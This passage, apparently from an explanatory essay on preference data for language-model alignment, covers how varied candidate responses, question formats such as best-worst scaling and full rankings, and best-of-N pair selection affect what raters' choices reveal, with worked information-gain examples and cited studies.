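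Near-identical candidates are also poor training material. The DPO gradient for a pair is proportional to the difference between $\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x)$ and $\nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)$. If the two responses are the same text, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. If they share only an opening, the shared tokens' contributions cancel, and only the tokens after it contribute to the gradient.

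### How much a choice reveals

Robotics researchers met this problem when they began to teach robots by showing people several possible movements and asking which they preferred. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, measured the value of such a question by its information gain:

$$I = H(\text{choice}) - \mathbb{E}\big(H(\text{choice} \mid \text{preference})\big)$$

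$H$ is entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$ over the possible choices, which measures in bits how unpredictable the choice is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the developer's uncertainty about what the rater will choose. The second is the uncertainty that noise would leave even if the developer already knew the rater's preference, averaged over the possible preferences. A choice among K candidates can yield at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 1 bit for a pair and 2 bits for a set of four.

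In the grief example, suppose half the raters are devout and half are secular, and the developer doesn't know which type is answering. The table shows what one choice between two responses reveals about the rater's type:

| The two candidates | Devout raters pick the first | Secular raters pick the first | Entropy of the choice | Entropy once the type is known | Information about the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
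| Identical | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly religious, slightly secular | 60% | 40% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Clearly religious, clearly secular | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Well written, garbled | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

With two clearly different styles, a single choice moves the developer's estimate that the rater is devout from 50% to either 90% or 10%. Learning as much from the slightly different responses would take at least 19 choices. The responses in the last pair differ a great deal, but both types of rater react to them in the same way, so a model can learn from the pair that people dislike garbled text, but not how raters differ.

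The choice is equally unpredictable in the first three rows, so unpredictability alone is a bad guide to which question to ask. Volume removal, an earlier method in robotics, favoured questions whose answers were all equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options is an optimal choice under that method, even though it has the lowest possible information gain. They also give the example of learning how fast a self-driving car's owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking about 24.9 versus 25.1 would cut the range in half if people could feel the difference, but they can't, so their answers would be close to random.

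### What people prefer and what models write

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models naturally write responses as varied as people's preferences. If they did, developers could simply sample several responses and show them to raters. For the study, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose among four short responses.

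For most prompts, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, diversity). Two responses represented opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

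The group scored each choice 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression end, 0.5 for the balanced response and 0 for the other end, then averaged each person's scores. The averages centred on "balanced" in every country, with a substantial share of people in each of the four combinations of values. The countries were similar to one another, and most of the variation was between people in the same country.

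The group then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts. A judge built on GPT-4o, which agreed with the researchers' labels in 80 to 91% of test cases, compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly every model's average fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, even by a generous measure that counted a person as matched if both of their scores were at least as high as the lowest score any model received. The lean toward secular-rational and self-expression values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

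The 41% figure excludes every case in which a person picked the default Llama answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Including those choices shifts the scores toward self-expression, though many people in every country stay on the survival side. The survey is therefore good evidence that people want different things from a chatbot, but weaker evidence that most of them are unhappy with what models write by default.

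For collecting comparisons, it matters most that a set of four responses includes at least one of each kind. Asking for four responses with diverse values in a single prompt raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% under independent sampling to 60%, and the share with an answer that leaned toward survival values from 30% to 53%. The prompt did not mention tradition or survival, so the models could already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

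Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, meaning that once a set contains one kind of response, another of the same kind becomes less likely. Independent sampling can't have this property, because the model writes each response without seeing the others. With a joint prompt, the model has the first response in its context when it writes the second.

A rough calculation shows how many independent responses a developer would need to catch up. If each response has probability $p$ of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one traditional response with probability $1 - (1-p)^4$. That probability is 15% when $p$ is about 4%, and at that rate a developer would need 23 independent responses to reach 60%. The calculation assumes that $p$ is the same for every prompt and model. If some prompts almost never draw a traditional answer, the developer would need more responses.

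### Training on varied candidates

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models learn more from candidate sets with wider coverage. They took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that often concern values, and gave each prompt three alternative candidate sets. For the first, Llama-3.3-70B wrote four responses independently. The second contained PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. For the third, Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four responses from the joint prompt.

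A GPT-4o judge then simulated a rater who always prefers, for example, the more traditional response. The group used the resulting choices to adapt two Llama models in four ways: putting ten examples of chosen responses into the prompt, SFT, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each new response with the average of several others to the same prompt. The table shows how often the adapted 8-billion-parameter model's answers beat the original model's when the goal was traditional values. A rate of 50% means no change.

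| Training | One model, independent samples | 21 models | One model, joint prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| SFT | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |

The model learned nothing about tradition from independent samples. When the judge found no difference between the leading candidates, the program chose one arbitrarily, so many labels were effectively random, as in the first row of the earlier table. Generating candidates with 21 models helped a little, and generating them with one model and a joint prompt helped far more.

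Even for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured, the joint prompt raised the win rate after DPO from 53% to 70%. It gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of the four values, two model sizes and four methods. The exception was the smaller model with ten survival-oriented examples in its prompt, which beat the original only 43% of the time.

Some of the joint prompt's gain under GRPO could come from a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model. The researchers set this penalty separately for each run to stop the models from collapsing into refusals or other useless output, and it was often several times lower with the joint prompt. For traditional values, though, the penalty was the same for both sets written by Llama-3.3-70B, and the smaller model's win rate still rose from 51% to 83%. The DPO runs used the same penalty for nearly every combination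 and showed gains of similar size.

The same judge labelled the training data and evaluated the trained models. This works for testing whether a model can learn whatever preference produced its labels, because the judge makes the same errors in labelling and evaluation. But it doesn't show that traditional people would like the trained model better. The judge also considered only values, so a more traditional answer could win even if it was less helpful. And because each model learned a single value, the experiment shows that varied candidates make a preference learnable, but not that the trained model gives varied answers.

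The group then built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the annotator chooses among four responses by Llama-3.3-70B. In the first turn of a conversation, three responses come from a joint prompt and the fourth is the model's default answer. In later turns, all four come from a joint prompt.

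At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much raters disagree about the same candidates. In 44% of the comparisons, the annotator also explained the choice. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn what each person likes. The sample still has gaps, because annotators needed some English to follow the instructions and were more educated than the general population.

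### Other sources of variety

The most familiar way to vary a model's output is to raise its temperature, a setting that divides the logits before they turn into probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Zhang and colleagues found no steady relationship between temperature and the coverage of values. This is understandable, since randomness in the choice of words mostly produces different wordings of the same attitude.

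Drawing candidates from several models works better if the models differ in ways raters care about. The 21 models in PRISM came from different developers but tended to express similar values. They do differ in ability, so mixing strong and weak models reliably produces responses of different quality. Language may be another source of variety. Some models express different values in Hindi than in English, so Zhang and colleagues suggest generating answers in one language and translating them into another, but they did not try it.

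A developer can also change the procedure that picks the tokens. The 2016 chatbot by Asghar and colleagues penalized a word if another reply already had it in the same position, most strongly for the first word. This discourages pairs like "I don't know" and "I really don't know", which start with the same word. But the method compares words, not meanings, so it would not penalize the pair "I'm sorry for your loss" and "My condolences to you", even though a grieving user would hardly care which one appeared.

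Joint prompting takes little compute and produces responses that differ in meaning, but how they differ depends on what the prompt asks for. Asking for "diverse values" suits personal advice, while a request for code would need a prompt that asks for different algorithms, so someone has to know in advance which differences matter to raters. The model also writes these responses under an unusual instruction, so they are not samples of what it would say to a user. This matters for training methods that work best on the model's own ordinary output.

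### Choosing which comparisons to show

A developer can generate many responses and pay raters to judge only the most useful sets, instead of writing more varied responses. Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, called optimal design, in which they choose which measurements to take when each one is expensive. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extended it to sets of K responses.

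Their method describes response $j$ to prompt $i$ by a vector of numerical features, $\phi_{i,j}$, and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are unknown, and the raters' rankings serve to estimate them. If $q_i$ is the share of all ratings that go to candidate set $i$, the method chooses the shares that maximize

$$\log \det \sum_i q_i \sum_{j<k} (\phi_{i,j} - \phi_{i,k})(\phi_{i,j} - \phi_{i,k})^\top$$

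The determinant is large when the compared responses differ in every direction of the feature space, and zero if there is any direction in which none of them differ. Identical responses add nothing because their difference is zero. Maximizing the determinant also minimizes the largest uncertainty about any of the candidate sets.

Suppose condolence messages differ only in length and religious tone. Of 100 pairs, 99 differ by one unit in length and one differs by one unit in tone. The determinant is the share of ratings spent on length times the share spent on tone. Choosing pairs at random gives 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The design that maximizes it gives half of all ratings to the single pair that differs in tone, for a determinant of 0.25. Out of 1,000 ratings, 500 would concern tone, compared with about 10 under random choice.

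Mukherjee and colleagues needed 150 rankings to order the answers to 2,000 questions, with five answers each, as accurately as the best competing method did with 500. For 2,000 questions with two answers each, they needed 300 rankings instead of 1,000. These results come from simulated raters who followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly and whose rewards were weighted sums of the features, assumptions that human raters fit less closely.

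In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) object that such designs consider only how uncertain an estimate is, not how large it is. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.3 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the developer already knows which response is better. In the second pair, either response could be better. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and ask raters about the pair with the highest result, which here is the second pair (0.2, compared with −0.5 for the first).

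They prove that the savings can be large. Their example has $d$ unrelated pairs, and the reward difference is 1 in all of them except one, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. A method that considers only uncertainty needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to get every pair right, while their method needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

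Zhao and Jun conclude that near-ties are informative. This is compatible with the case against near-identical responses, because two responses can be equally good for different reasons. If one is warmer and the other more practical, a rater's choice shows how that person weighs warmth against practical help. Two copies of the same text are also tied, but choosing between them gives no information about the rater's preferences.

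Their goal of predicting the winner of every pair may still be too demanding. In the example, about half of the 200 labels go to a single pair in which raters prefer the better response only 52% of the time. People who are that close to indifferent lose little if the reward model gets the pair wrong.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) applies a related idea to finding the best of several models with few labels. Its rule favours prompts where the leading models give dissimilar answers, because similar answers are unlikely to show which model is better.

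Whether careful selection produces a better language model is a separate question, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* has the broadest test. For each prompt, 30 models from 12 families wrote a response, and a reward model estimated how good each one was and how uncertain that estimate was. Different selection rules then picked two of the 30, and a language model judged which was better. Each resulting dataset of about 60,000 pairs trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table gives the gains in percentage points for five of the nine rules:

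| Which two responses the rule picks | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two, at random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A likely best and a likely worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random. For the reward model, it did about as well as random choice, since the difference was under 2 points, which the researchers treat as noise. Choosing likely winners did badly for both DPO and the reward model, because it mostly compared two strong answers. The two rules for finding pairs with a large gap in quality did best overall, and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones.

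These results are compatible with the information-gain argument, because the benchmarks measure things like correct arithmetic and following instructions, on which raters mostly agree. A pair with a large gap in quality, like the well-written and garbled messages in the earlier table, helps teach a model what everyone wants but doesn't show how people's preferences differ. To learn about disagreement, a developer needs pairs of responses that are similar in quality but differ in other ways.

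The savings are also only in labels, since all 30 models still have to run on every prompt to show a judge two of the responses. When the judge is a language model, labels are cheap, so generating the candidates may cost more than it saves. The savings are more likely to justify that cost when the raters are doctors or lawyers, whose labels are expensive.

### What variety costs

Making candidates more varied can make the best of them worse. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, participants chose among four responses from Llama-3.3-70B: its default answer and three written to represent particular values. They chose the default 35 to 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, so the other three were, on the whole, less appealing. The quality of the chosen response can matter a great deal in training, so a set made up only of deliberate contrasts may teach the model about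 values at the expense of general quality. Including the default answer, as Community Alignment does in the first turn, limits the loss. No experiment has yet compared training with and without it.

Candidates can also differ in ways unrelated to what the developer wants to learn. Suppose the religious and the secular message differ in length, with either one equally likely to be longer, and half of all raters pick the longer one. The chance that a devout rater picks the religious message then falls from 90% to 70%, and the information each choice provides about the rater's type falls from 0.53 bits to 0.12. If the religious message is always longer, a reward model may learn to prefer length. The joint prompt for Community Alignment includes an instruction to leave out openings such as "As a X" or "From Y perspective", so that raters judge the answer and not its label, but it has no instruction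 to make the answers equal in length.

The harm from a bad response also depends on who reads it. A paid annotator loses a few seconds, but a user who came for help gets a worse product. After the remark about lying in bed with pizza, the chatbot by Asghar and colleagues offered "Good idea", "Ok" and "Why not?", but also "Does he" and "I can't do that again!", which added variety but made no sense. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that systems that learn by experimenting on live users can harm the experience by exploring too much, which is one reason they fixed their design in advance.

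Bıyık and colleagues account for the burden of answering when they choose questions. They subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and stop asking when even the best remaining question has a negative value. In the grief example, the first choice between a clearly religious and a clearly secular message yields 0.53 bits and leaves the developer 90% sure of the rater's type. A second choice of the same kind yields only 0.21 bits. If the developer sets the penalty at 0.25 bits per question to reflect the demand on a grieving user's attention, the system should ask once and then stop.

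## What to ask the rater

After a rater reads four candidate responses, the developer can ask for only the best one, the best two in order, the best and the worst, or a full ranking. The developer can also show the rater just two responses, or ask for a separate score for each response. More detailed questions reveal more about the rater's judgments, but they take longer to answer and the extra detail is less reliable.

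### How much an answer can reveal

A complete ranking of four candidates determines which is better in each of the six possible pairs. The table shows how many of these six comparisons each kind of answer determines, and the most bits of information it can carry.

| Question about four candidates | Possible answers | Maximum bits | Pairs settled | Bits left after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two is better? | 2 | 1.00 | 1 of 6 | 0.36 |
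| Which is best? | 4 | 2.00 | 3 of 6 | 0.63 |
| Which are the best two, in order? | 12 | 3.58 | 5 of 6 | 1.14 |
| Which is best and which is worst? | 12 | 3.58 | 5 of 6 | 1.21 |
| What is the full ranking? | 24 | 4.58 | 6 of 6 | 1.40 |
| What score from 1 to 7 does each deserve? | 2,401 | 11.23 | up to 6 of 6 | depends on how raters use the scale |

If the rater names the best and worst of four responses, only the order of the middle two remains unknown, so two choices settle five of the six pairs. The share of pairs settled falls as the set grows, to 15 of 36 with nine responses.

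Real raters give less information than the maximum because their answers are partly random. The last column shows how much they give in one example. The four responses have the rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, as in the grief example, and the developer knows these values but not which response has which. The rater forms a ranking according to the Plackett-Luce model and reports the part the developer asked for. Even if the developer knew the true order, the rater's pick of a best response would still have an entropy of 1.37 bits, since the rater picks the response with the highest reward only 64% of the time. The pick therefore gives 2.00 − 1.37 = 0.63 bits of information about the order.

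After the rater picks the best of four responses, asking for the worst adds 0.58 bits of information, nearly as much as the first pick, and requires no further reading. Ordering the two middle responses adds only another 0.19 bits.

### Whether longer lists help

If four candidates are better than two, ten might be better still. Whether they are depends on what the rater reports. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied a learner that has $n$ items, shows K of them at a time and wants to find one that is close to the best. "Close" means that it would beat the best item with a probability above $1/2 - \varepsilon$. If the rater names only the winner, the number of questions needed is on the order of

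$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of failure. K does not appear in the formula. With 20 responses, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a 5% risk, the learner needs about 6,000 questions, leaving out constant factors, whether it shows two responses at a time or ten. A larger set tests more responses at once, but each question still produces exactly one win, and more responses compete for it.

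If the rater instead gives the top $m$ responses in order, the number of questions falls by a factor of $m$, so asking for the top three would cut 6,000 questions to 2,000. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) extends the result for raters who pick only a winner to the harder task of ranking all the items, and larger sets again speed up learning by at most a constant factor.

That constant factor can still matter to a developer who pays for each question. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (Nguyen, 2022) analyses how many choices are needed to find the few best items overall when people choose one item from each random set. For sets of K items, the number scales as 1 + 1/K, which is 1.5 for pairs, 1.25 for sets of four and 1.125 for sets of eight, and never falls below 1. For full rankings, the paper cites an earlier result that the number scales as 1/K,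 so it keeps falling as the sets grow. These rates don't give exact savings, but simulations with 50 items and sets of two, four, six and eight showed the same diminishing returns for single choices.

Longer lists help most when the responses are easy to tell apart. *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (2017) shows that list length affects only one term in the number of comparisons needed, $n/K$, which is the number of lists of $K$ it takes to show each of $n$ responses once. If one response out of 100 is plainly the best, 25 lists of four can replace 50 pairs. If several are nearly as good, most of the comparisons are needed to separate them, and longer lists save little.

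For full rankings, the most recent theory is more encouraging. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier guarantees for learning from rankings failed to improve as K grew, and could even get worse, although a longer ranking plainly contains more information. They proved a guarantee that does improve. After $T$ rankings of K responses each, the reward of the response that the learner considers best falls short of the true best by at most about

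$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{T K}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe a response. Going from pairs to rankings of eight halves this bound, or reaches the same bound with a quarter as many rankings. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a second term that matters only when $T$ is small. In tests on two public collections of questions and answers, the shortfall also shrank as K rose from 2 to 7.

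All these results assume that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, and Lee and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They simulated a rater's preferences with a reward model, so their simulation doesn't account for fatigue. A person who ranks seven long answers may be much less careful with the sixth than with the first.

The Plackett-Luce model also implies that adding a third response never changes the odds between the first two, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Real choices can violate it. Suppose half the raters are devout and always choose a religious message of condolence over a secular one, while the other half always choose the secular one. Each message gets 50% of the votes. Now add a near-copy of the secular message. The religious message still gets 50%, but the other raters split their votes evenly between the two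 secular messages, which get 25% each. A developer who fits the Plackett-Luce model to these choices will conclude that the religious message beats the original secular one 67% of the time.

Full rankings would avoid this error if the developer counted wins pair by pair, because half the raters would still rank the religious message above the secular one and half would rank it below. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, warn that training methods built on this assumption can reward responses that people don't prefer, and that the problem hinders new question formats. A developer who moves from pairs to longer lists should therefore keep near-copies off the list.

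### What an answer costs

The theory measures efficiency by the number of questions, but developers pay raters for their time. Suppose a rater needs one minute to read a response and ten seconds to compare two. Finding the best of four takes three comparisons, finding the best and the worst takes four, and a full ranking takes up to five. With the noisy figures from the table, a pair yields 0.17 bits per minute, the best of four 0.14, the best and worst 0.26, and the full ranking 0.29. Under these assumptions, asking only for the best of four yields the least information per minute, because the rater reads four responses but reports only one choice.

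By these numbers, full rankings are better only if the rater stays equally careful throughout. Even then, some parts of a ranking are more reliable than others. In the example, the response ranked first is the true best 64% of the time, and the one ranked last is the true worst 70% of the time. The second and third places are right only 46% and 48% of the time, because the rater can mistakenly place a middle response either too high or too low. Fatigue would presumably make this worse.

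Best-worst scaling is a survey method that asks raters for only the best and worst items in a small set, so they don't have to rank the middle items, which they do unreliably. It usually shows four items at a time and scores each one by the share of its appearances in which people picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst. A response that appears in ten sets and is picked as best in six and worst in one scores 0.5. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) uses this method with a language model as the rater.

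*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with separate scores. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, either on a nine-point scale or by picking the most positive and most negative of four. To measure reliability, the researchers split the answers into two random halves, ranked the terms from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers as the rating scale.

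The advantage was much larger for difficult items. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with the rating scale. When 180 terms came up a second time, minutes to days later, workers changed their own ratings in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points.

The 70% saving is in the number of answers. The rating scale took ten answers per term to reach 0.95, so people read each term ten times. Best-worst scaling took only three answers per term, but each answer covered four terms, so people read each term twelve times. Reading a single word takes almost no time, but reading is most of the work when responses are several paragraphs long, and the saving could then disappear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how much effort either kind of question required.

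*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories. If that ratio held for each answer, a developer who needed only 30% as many answers with best-worst scaling would still spend 35% more time. To compare alternatives, the researchers had workers judge how positive 100 product reviews were. A plain slider did as well as a seven-point scale and better than the other formats they tried. The average slider position correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings. The paper recommends the slider for large collections, where best-worst scaling becomes too expensive.

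Sliders may work less well for comparing chatbot responses. A product review has a fairly clear sentiment, and a rater's score can be checked against the reviewer's star rating. The quality of a condolence message depends more on the reader, and OpenAI found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores to generated text.

Han and colleagues also compared two ways of asking workers about four reviews. In one, workers ticked the most positive and the most negative. In the other, they dragged all four into order along a vertical bar, with the spacing showing how much the reviews differed. Ticking boxes gave results that varied less around the true star ratings and misplaced fewer reviews. The two screens differed in more than the question asked, but the result suggests that asking people for the whole order can make even the ends of the ranking less accurate.

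Some raters also save effort by not reading everything. Suppose 20% of raters always click the first response, and the one-line condolence, which wins 3% of honest votes, is always shown first. Its share rises to 23%. If the developer shuffles the order for each rater, its share is 8%, and the best response's share falls from 64% to 57%. Shuffling removes the advantage of being first, but it can't recover the information lost to careless clicks, which still make the four responses look more alike than they are.

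### The case for one pair at a time

Some researchers avoid lists altogether. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserAlign, a system that helps one user find a response they like in a pool of 20 or more, without training the language model. It shows two responses at a time, the current favourite and the challenger that could most plausibly beat it. After each choice, it rules out every description of the user's taste that conflicts with the choices so far. It stops when no remaining challenger looks much better than the favourite.

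They argue that picking the best response from a large pool is impractical because the user has to scan all of it, while comparing two responses takes one small decision. In simulations with a pool of 1,000 responses to food questions, the user preferred the system's selection to the model's default answer 91% of the time after ten comparisons and 97% after 20.

Their study with 960 paid participants supports the approach on a smaller scale. Participants who chose among 20 food suggestions by their own tastes preferred the final selection to the default 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. With randomly chosen pairs, the figures were 73% and 77%. For pictures, the advantage over random pairs was only two to three points, within the margin of error.

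This is good evidence for choosing pairs carefully, but it doesn't show that pairs are better than short lists. Pădurean and colleagues did not test questions with three or four options, and they leave rankings to future work. Finding the best of 20 responses by playing the current winner against each remaining response takes 19 comparisons if the user is consistent. UserAlign's strictest setting needed 19 to 21 in the simulations with text, no fewer than this simple procedure. It needed fewer when it stopped earlier, at about 11 comparisons, and by then its choice already beat the default in 91 to 100% of cases.

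Picking the best response from a short list also takes less work than one would expect from the argument against large pools. A rater picking the best of four responses only has to remember the best one so far, while ranking them means placing every response relative to the others. For users who want an answer, picking the best may be no extra work, since they have to decide which one to use anyway. Ranking the other three would only benefit the developer. Asking only for the best is therefore easier to justify with users than with paid raters, who have to read everything and can mark the worst response with little extra effort.

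### What a choice leaves out

A user who picks one response out of four may still think the other three are good. Suppose one rater would score the four responses 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10, and another would score the same four responses 4, 3, 3 and 2. Both would rank them the same way, so even a full ranking would not show that the first rater would happily have used any of the four and the second wanted none of them.

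An additional button, "none of these is acceptable", provides this information. In the Plackett-Luce model it acts as one more candidate, with a reward $r_0$ that marks the point at which a response becomes good enough:

$$P(\text{none}) = \frac{e^{r_0}}{e^{r_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

If $r_0$ is 0 and the candidates have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, raters press the button 8% of the time. If every candidate's reward is 3 lower, they press it 64% of the time, even though the odds among the four responses don't change. The button also keeps the least bad of four poor responses from becoming an example for the model to imitate.

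Ties are a different problem, because a rater who has no preference but must choose will pick at random, and that answer looks like any other. Across many raters, the random choices cancel out, so *Word Affect Intensities* (2017), which uses best-worst scaling to measure how much anger or joy a word expresses, treats disagreement as useful. If people can't agree which of two words is stronger, the words rightly get similar scores.

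An even split in preferences can mean that raters are indifferent, or that two groups want opposite things, as devout and secular raters might. A developer who wants one model for everyone can ignore indifference but not division. Letting raters answer "about equal" helps distinguish the two, because most indifferent raters will choose it and few with a strong preference will. But tired raters may also choose it to avoid a hard decision.

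Separate scores show both ties and overall quality, but people use scales differently. Han and colleagues note that one reviewer may give five stars to anything that isn't bad, while another reserves them for products that exceed expectations. One remedy they tried was comparing an item only with others that the same person had scored. A developer could also ask the rater to choose a response and then score only that one, which would show how good it was without four separate ratings.

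A written reason can explain why the rater chose a response. If someone picks a religious message that is also the longest, a comment such as "I liked that it mentioned prayer" shows which feature mattered, which the click alone doesn't. Writing a reason takes longer than clicking, so a developer may want to request reasons for only some comparisons.

### A public interface in use

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website of the same name that relies on visitors to volunteer their judgements. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, react to individual messages and vote for the better conversation. The site then reveals which models answered and estimates how much energy they used.

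Between October 2024 and February 2026, the platform collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, about 89% of them in French, for a changing selection of models that now numbers 104. Visitors need no account and receive no payment. Asking them about a single pair has clear advantages over asking a more informative question, because they can leave if they find the task tedious. The reactions add some of the detail a single vote lacks by showing which message in a long conversation the visitor liked or disliked.

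Termignon and colleagues list several reasons to treat the votes with care. Some visitors may vote without reading both answers, or judge by length, tone and formatting. A model may seem better just because it responds faster, and research they cite has found that the opening of a response disproportionately affects people's judgements. Visitors may also type short test questions instead of requests they care about. A vote between two answers may not show how good either is, and a visitor may not notice a missing fact or a safety problem if both answers share it.

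Letting visitors vote without accounts makes participation easy but limits what researchers can learn from the votes. They can't follow one person's preferences over time or compare groups of people, so when votes for two answers are evenly split, they can't directly tell whether voters are indifferent or divided. Developers also can't use every judged pair for DPO, because the licences let them analyse the responses of proprietary models and some open ones but not train on them.

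## How many candidates to draw and which pairs to keep

Many developers keep a single pair per prompt for training rather than collecting rankings. They sample K responses and have a rater, usually a reward model, pick the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either drawn at random from the rest ("best against random") or the lowest-scoring one ("best against worst"). At K = 2 the two methods give the same pair.

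In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on pairs of the best and worst responses to a prompt, while other groups were starting to use such pairs for DPO. The practice continues in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe how people explain events. For each prompt, the project keeps the highest- and lowest-scored candidates, drops the pair if their scores differ by less than 0.5, and filters out near-duplicates.

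A larger K gives a better chosen response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that K also determines which responses the data compares, so a better chosen response is not enough reason to draw as many candidates as possible.

### The reward that the pairs teach

The analysis assumes a rater who never makes a mistake. It describes each response by its percentile F, the share of the model's responses to that prompt that are no better. A response is the best of K if the other K − 1 are all worse. This happens with probability $F^{K-1}$ if the model has so many possible responses that each one is rare.

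The mathematics is simplest when the rejected response is a fresh draw from the model, independent of the candidate set. Two responses at percentiles F and F′ can then appear in the data in either order, and the order with F chosen is $(F/F')^{K-1}$ times as common as the reverse. The Bradley-Terry model converts these odds into a difference in rewards, called the margin, by taking their logarithm:

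$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = (K-1)\,\log\frac{F}{F'}$$

For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the results are:

| K | Margin | How often the better one is chosen when the two are paired | Chance that the best of K is in the lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 8.8 | over 99.9% | 0.0015% |

A fresh draw beats the best of K responses with probability 1/(K + 1), or 20% of the time at K = 4.

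The learned reward always ranks responses correctly, but its size is a poor measure of their quality. If a model writes 100 nearly perfect answers, the margin between the 90th and the 50th percentile is the same as for a model whose answers range from excellent to useless. The margin also depends on K, which is not a property of the responses.

This affects any policy trained against the reward model. If the candidates come from the reference model, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $F^{(K-1)/\beta}$, which is equivalent to drawing 1 + (K − 1)/β responses and keeping the best. With β = 0.1, this is the best of 11 responses if K was 2, and the best of 151 if K was 16. Raising K without changing β therefore has the same effect as lowering β.

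In practice, both responses come from the same candidate set, so the rejected one is never better than the chosen one. No pair contradicts another, and training can keep lowering the loss by widening the margins until it reaches the limits of the reward model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the rewards learned from best-against-random pairs nevertheless approach the formula as K grows. Best-against-worst pairs approach a similar formula with F/(1 − F) in place of F. At K = 4, this gives a margin of 6.6 between the 90th and 50th percentiles, compared with 1.76 for best-against-random pairs.

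### What a large K leaves out

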